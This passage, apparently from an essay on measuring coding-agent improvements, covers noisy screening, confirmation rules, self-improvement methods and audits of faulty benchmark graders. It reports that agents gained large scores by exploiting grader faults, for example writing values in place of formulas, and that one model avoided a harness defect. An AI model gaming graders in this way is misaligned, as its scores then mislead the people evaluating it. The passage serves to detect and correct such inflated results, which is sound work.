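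A small screen is still useful. If one of six variants succeeds 80% of the time and the others 50%, five runs each will put the best one first 57% of the time (with ties broken at random), compared with 17% for a blind pick. Confirming the result takes more runs, about 36 per arm by the usual formula for telling 80% from 50%, or $18,000 at the lower MirrorCode price.

### Three leads tested on new tasks

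The most detailed published record of this design comes from drydock-eval, a kit for testing small coding agents. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes three attempts to improve an agent that uses Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The first attempt changed the prompt, the second changed how the agent edits files, and the third added a step by a second agent. All three screens used the same 48 tasks and ran each task twice in each arm. The first screen compared five variants with the baseline, and the other two compared two variants each.

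| Change | Successes in the screen (96 runs per arm) | Lead | Successes on new tasks | Gain | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 25 against 19 | +6.2 points | 62 against 63 of 288 | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| File editing | 22 against 21 | +1.0 points | 101 against 103 of 512 | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| Second agent | 25 against 20 | +5.2 points | 118 against 97 of 512 | +4.10 points | 0.0405 |

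The first two leads disappeared. The paper estimates that luck alone would put the best of five identical variants 2.4 points ahead of the baseline on average, and the best of two 1.2 points ahead. Luck would produce leads at least as large as the three observed 9%, 59% and 10% of the time, respectively.

In the first screen, all five variants beat the baseline. All five comparisons used the same baseline runs, so this is weaker evidence that at least some of the changes helped than it seems. The baseline's total was 19 in that screen, compared with 21 and 20 in the other two, and a low baseline total increases every variant's lead.

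The baseline also ran twice on the 128 tasks used in the second and third confirmations. It succeeded 103 times and then 97 times, out of 512 runs each time, a difference of 1.17 points. The totals were close because most tasks ended the same way in all eight runs. The baseline never solved 83 of the 128 tasks (65%) and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. Some of the 83 may still be solvable, since an agent with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Chance differences between runs would give the gap between two arms a standard deviation of about 1.44 points, and the third candidate's gain was 2.9 times that.

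### Was the pass rule too strict?

The third candidate still failed. To pass, a candidate had to meet four conditions:

- It gained at least 3.45 points, equivalent to two of the 58 tasks on a competition leaderboard.
- Its one-sided p-value was 0.025 or lower.
- At least three code repositories improved, and the overall gain stayed positive after removing any one repository.
- It took at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline and had no more infrastructure errors.

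The first confirmation also required that no repository lose the equivalent of two tasks. The third candidate met every condition that applied to it except the one on the p-value, which was 0.0405.

That p-value comes from treating the tasks from each repository as a single unit, which tests whether the gain would carry over to other repositories. The choice of unit decided the outcome. The candidate did better than the baseline on 24 tasks and worse on 11. A sign test that treated those tasks as independent would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.020, low enough to pass. But most of the net gain came from three repositories that contained only 27 of the 128 tasks.

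The rule can miss real improvements. Before the third confirmation, the developer estimated that the rule would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. In simulations with 200 tasks, a gain of 5.2 points spread evenly passed about 90% of the time, but a gain confined to four repositories passed only 25% of the time.

There are also good reasons to distrust the third result. It was the third attempt, and correcting for that by dividing the 0.025 threshold by three would lower it to 0.0083. The developer had built the candidate after seeing the second result on the same 128 tasks. The baseline also did worse the second time, and the gain over its earlier total of 103 would have been 2.9 points, too small to pass.

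The rule was reasonable for a claim about other repositories. Relaxing it after seeing the results would have been much worse than missing one improvement, because in the simulations, dropping the worst tasks afterwards let a useless candidate pass 32% to 41% of the time. But someone who had to choose between the two agents that day should still have chosen the third candidate, unless its 10% longer running time mattered.

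Another confirmation would need fresh tasks, but the experiments had left only 100 of the 579 usable tasks untouched, and 68 of those came from one repository. Confirmation is also far too expensive for most long-running agents. The third confirmation took 1,024 runs, and that many runs would cost about $257,000 at the lower MirrorCode price.

### Automatic improvement and rebuilt agents

Methods that let an agent modify itself repeat the screening step automatically. Unlike PACE, most keep any change that raises the score.

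Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, argue that these methods produce good proposals but stall because the scores are too noisy to identify them. They tested seven methods with up to six models on four benchmarks. They used the methods to build agents 1,030 times and ran each finished agent on the test tasks 8 or 16 times.

This design separates variation between builds from variation between tests of the same build. When the same finished agent repeated the test suite, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The true scores of agents from separate builds had a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points. For the method whose builds varied most, the standard deviation was 12.3 points between builds and only 2.2 between repeated tests of one build. On Terminal-Bench, however, most of the variation usually came from testing.

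Zeng and colleagues then collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one build. The table shows what it takes to detect a 3.4-point margin with 80% power, and how often one build and one suite pass per method would identify the best of four methods.

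| Benchmark | Builds per method, each tested once | Builds per method, each tested many times | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time, and on Terminal-Bench a results table with one score per method is barely better than that. ALFWorld has the highest success rate in the last column, despite its noise, because the methods differ more there.

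The same problem affects each step inside a method. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of written instructions for an agent and tested each one many times. Some were better than others by more than luck could explain. But a selector that saw only one run of each of two candidates on a task picked the better one 49.7% of the time. Arithmetic explains most of this failure. If two candidates succeed 55% and 45% of the time, comparing one run of each and breaking ties with a coin toss picks the better one only 55% of the time.

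These errors add up over many rounds. In 16 builds on Terminal-Bench, the scores that two methods recorded for themselves rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. On a retest, the same agents' scores changed by between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Averaging 16 runs per validation task at each step, instead of using one, raised one method's mean final score from 61.4% to 64.4%.

### Large gains from faulty graders

A small experiment can mislead even when the effect is large. A 5–0 split is hard to attribute to luck, but a change can produce a large gain by exploiting a fault in the grader.

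Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks, using three models. For each improved agent, they picked the one instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, this instruction, usually a single sentence, reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the faulty graders and rescored the improved agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

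The table gives three examples, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Fault in the grader | Original agent | Improved agent | Original plus one sentence | Original and improved, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | counted every formula as an empty cell | 35.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 69.4% and 75.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | accepted only a bare whole number | 11.5% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 80.3% and 82.8% |
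| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | required almost exact wording | 73.1% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 93.9% and 93.2% |

For SpreadsheetBench, the sentence told the agent to write values instead of formulas. That helps it pass this grader, but doesn't make it better at working out what belongs in the cell.

Noisy selection favours such faults because their effects are large enough to stand out. Writing values added about 30 points under the faulty grader, and all eight builds of one method with a small model ended up doing it. Under the repaired grader it added about 6 points, and only 2 of 12 new agents still did it.

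Some large gains were real. On HotpotQA, where an agent has to combine facts from several articles, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because the agents had learned to find more of the right articles. On ALFWorld, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, and the researchers found no fault in the grader. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and changing that setting alone added 29 points in one build. This is encouraging for the notes file, which is also meant to restore history the agent has lost.

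The audit covered gains chosen for their size, so it doesn't show how often large gains in general come from faulty graders. The researchers also chose each added sentence after reading the improved agents' instructions. The test shows that one sentence was enough to produce most of the gain, but the other instructions may still have been useful.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a grader fault

Let *q* be the probability that an agent's finished work is correct, *a* the probability that the grader accepts correct work, and *b* the probability that it accepts incorrect work. The success rate in an experiment is then

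*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A change can raise this rate by raising *q*, which is what the engineer wants, or by raising *a* or *b*. Suppose the grader looks for the result in only one folder, which the task description never mentions. The agent does the work correctly in 80% of runs with or without notes. Without notes, it saves correct work in the right folder only a quarter of the time. With notes, it always uses the right folder because the location is written there. The success rate is 20% without notes and 80% with them.

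The rates would be the same if the grader were perfect and the notes file really raised correct work from 20% to 80%. Every possible sequence of successes and failures has the same probability under both explanations, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and even a thousand runs wouldn't change their relative odds. Exact tests can't distinguish them either. A small p-value would be correct, because the arms do differ in how often the grader accepts their work.

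A Bayesian who gives a grader fault its own prior probability can become more suspicious of a fault after a very large gain, if such gains are rarer among real improvements than among grader faults. But that suspicion comes from the prior, and the scores alone can't confirm it. Testing on new tasks doesn't help if the grader is the same. The SpreadsheetBench gains were on tasks not used to build the agents, so those gains could have passed a screen-and-confirm test easily.

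### How often tasks are faulty

Such faults are common even in carefully prepared benchmarks. Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, its tasks went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to exploit the graders. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%).

The most common defect, present in 57% of the 28 faulty tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. One grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but this requirement was not in the instructions. In 43% of the faulty tasks, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the memory, time or other resources were too limited for a correct solution to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one defect.

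The repairs raised some scores a great deal but barely changed the overall ranking of 19 agents. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.958 with the old one, and no agent moved by more than three places. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents in the audit lost accuracy. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%, because the old graders had often rejected valid work.

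The engineer has only one task, whereas a benchmark averages a few faulty tasks with many sound ones. If the task is like those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it has a 31% chance of having some defect and about an 18% chance of having instructions and a grader that disagree. Defects are dangerous when the notes help the agent get around them, while those that affect both arms equally will usually just hide a difference.

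### What reading the transcripts adds

A transcript records the agent's commands, their output and often its reasoning, so a reader can use it to distinguish between explanations that predict the same scores. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, measured a large improvement with a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model had started limiting how many rows its database queries returned. This is often sensible, but here it avoided a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

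Language models can help review tasks and run records, but people need to check what they find. In the Terminal-Bench audit, models examined each task's files together with records of earlier runs. The maintainers eventually repaired 57% of the tasks the models flagged, and the models had flagged 71% of all the repaired tasks. Models are less useful for deciding which agent is better. When Zeng and colleagues had a model read a single run of each candidate, it identified the better candidate 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the method.

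Someone who knows which arm won can find a plausible explanation in almost any transcript, so the engineer should test the explanation. One test is to add the suspected instruction to the agent that has no notes, as Zeng and colleagues did. Another is to regrade the saved work with a repaired grader, as Terminal-Bench now does when a new version changes only the grader.

The engineer testing the notes file should read all ten transcripts before running a confirmation test. If notes prevent repeated mistakes, the four failures without notes should show the agent repeating mistakes from earlier in the run, and the four successes with notes should show it opening the file and avoiding such a mistake. The 4–1 result would be poor evidence of this effect if the agent finished the work in the failed runs but the grader rejected it, or if the agent never opened the file in the successful runs.
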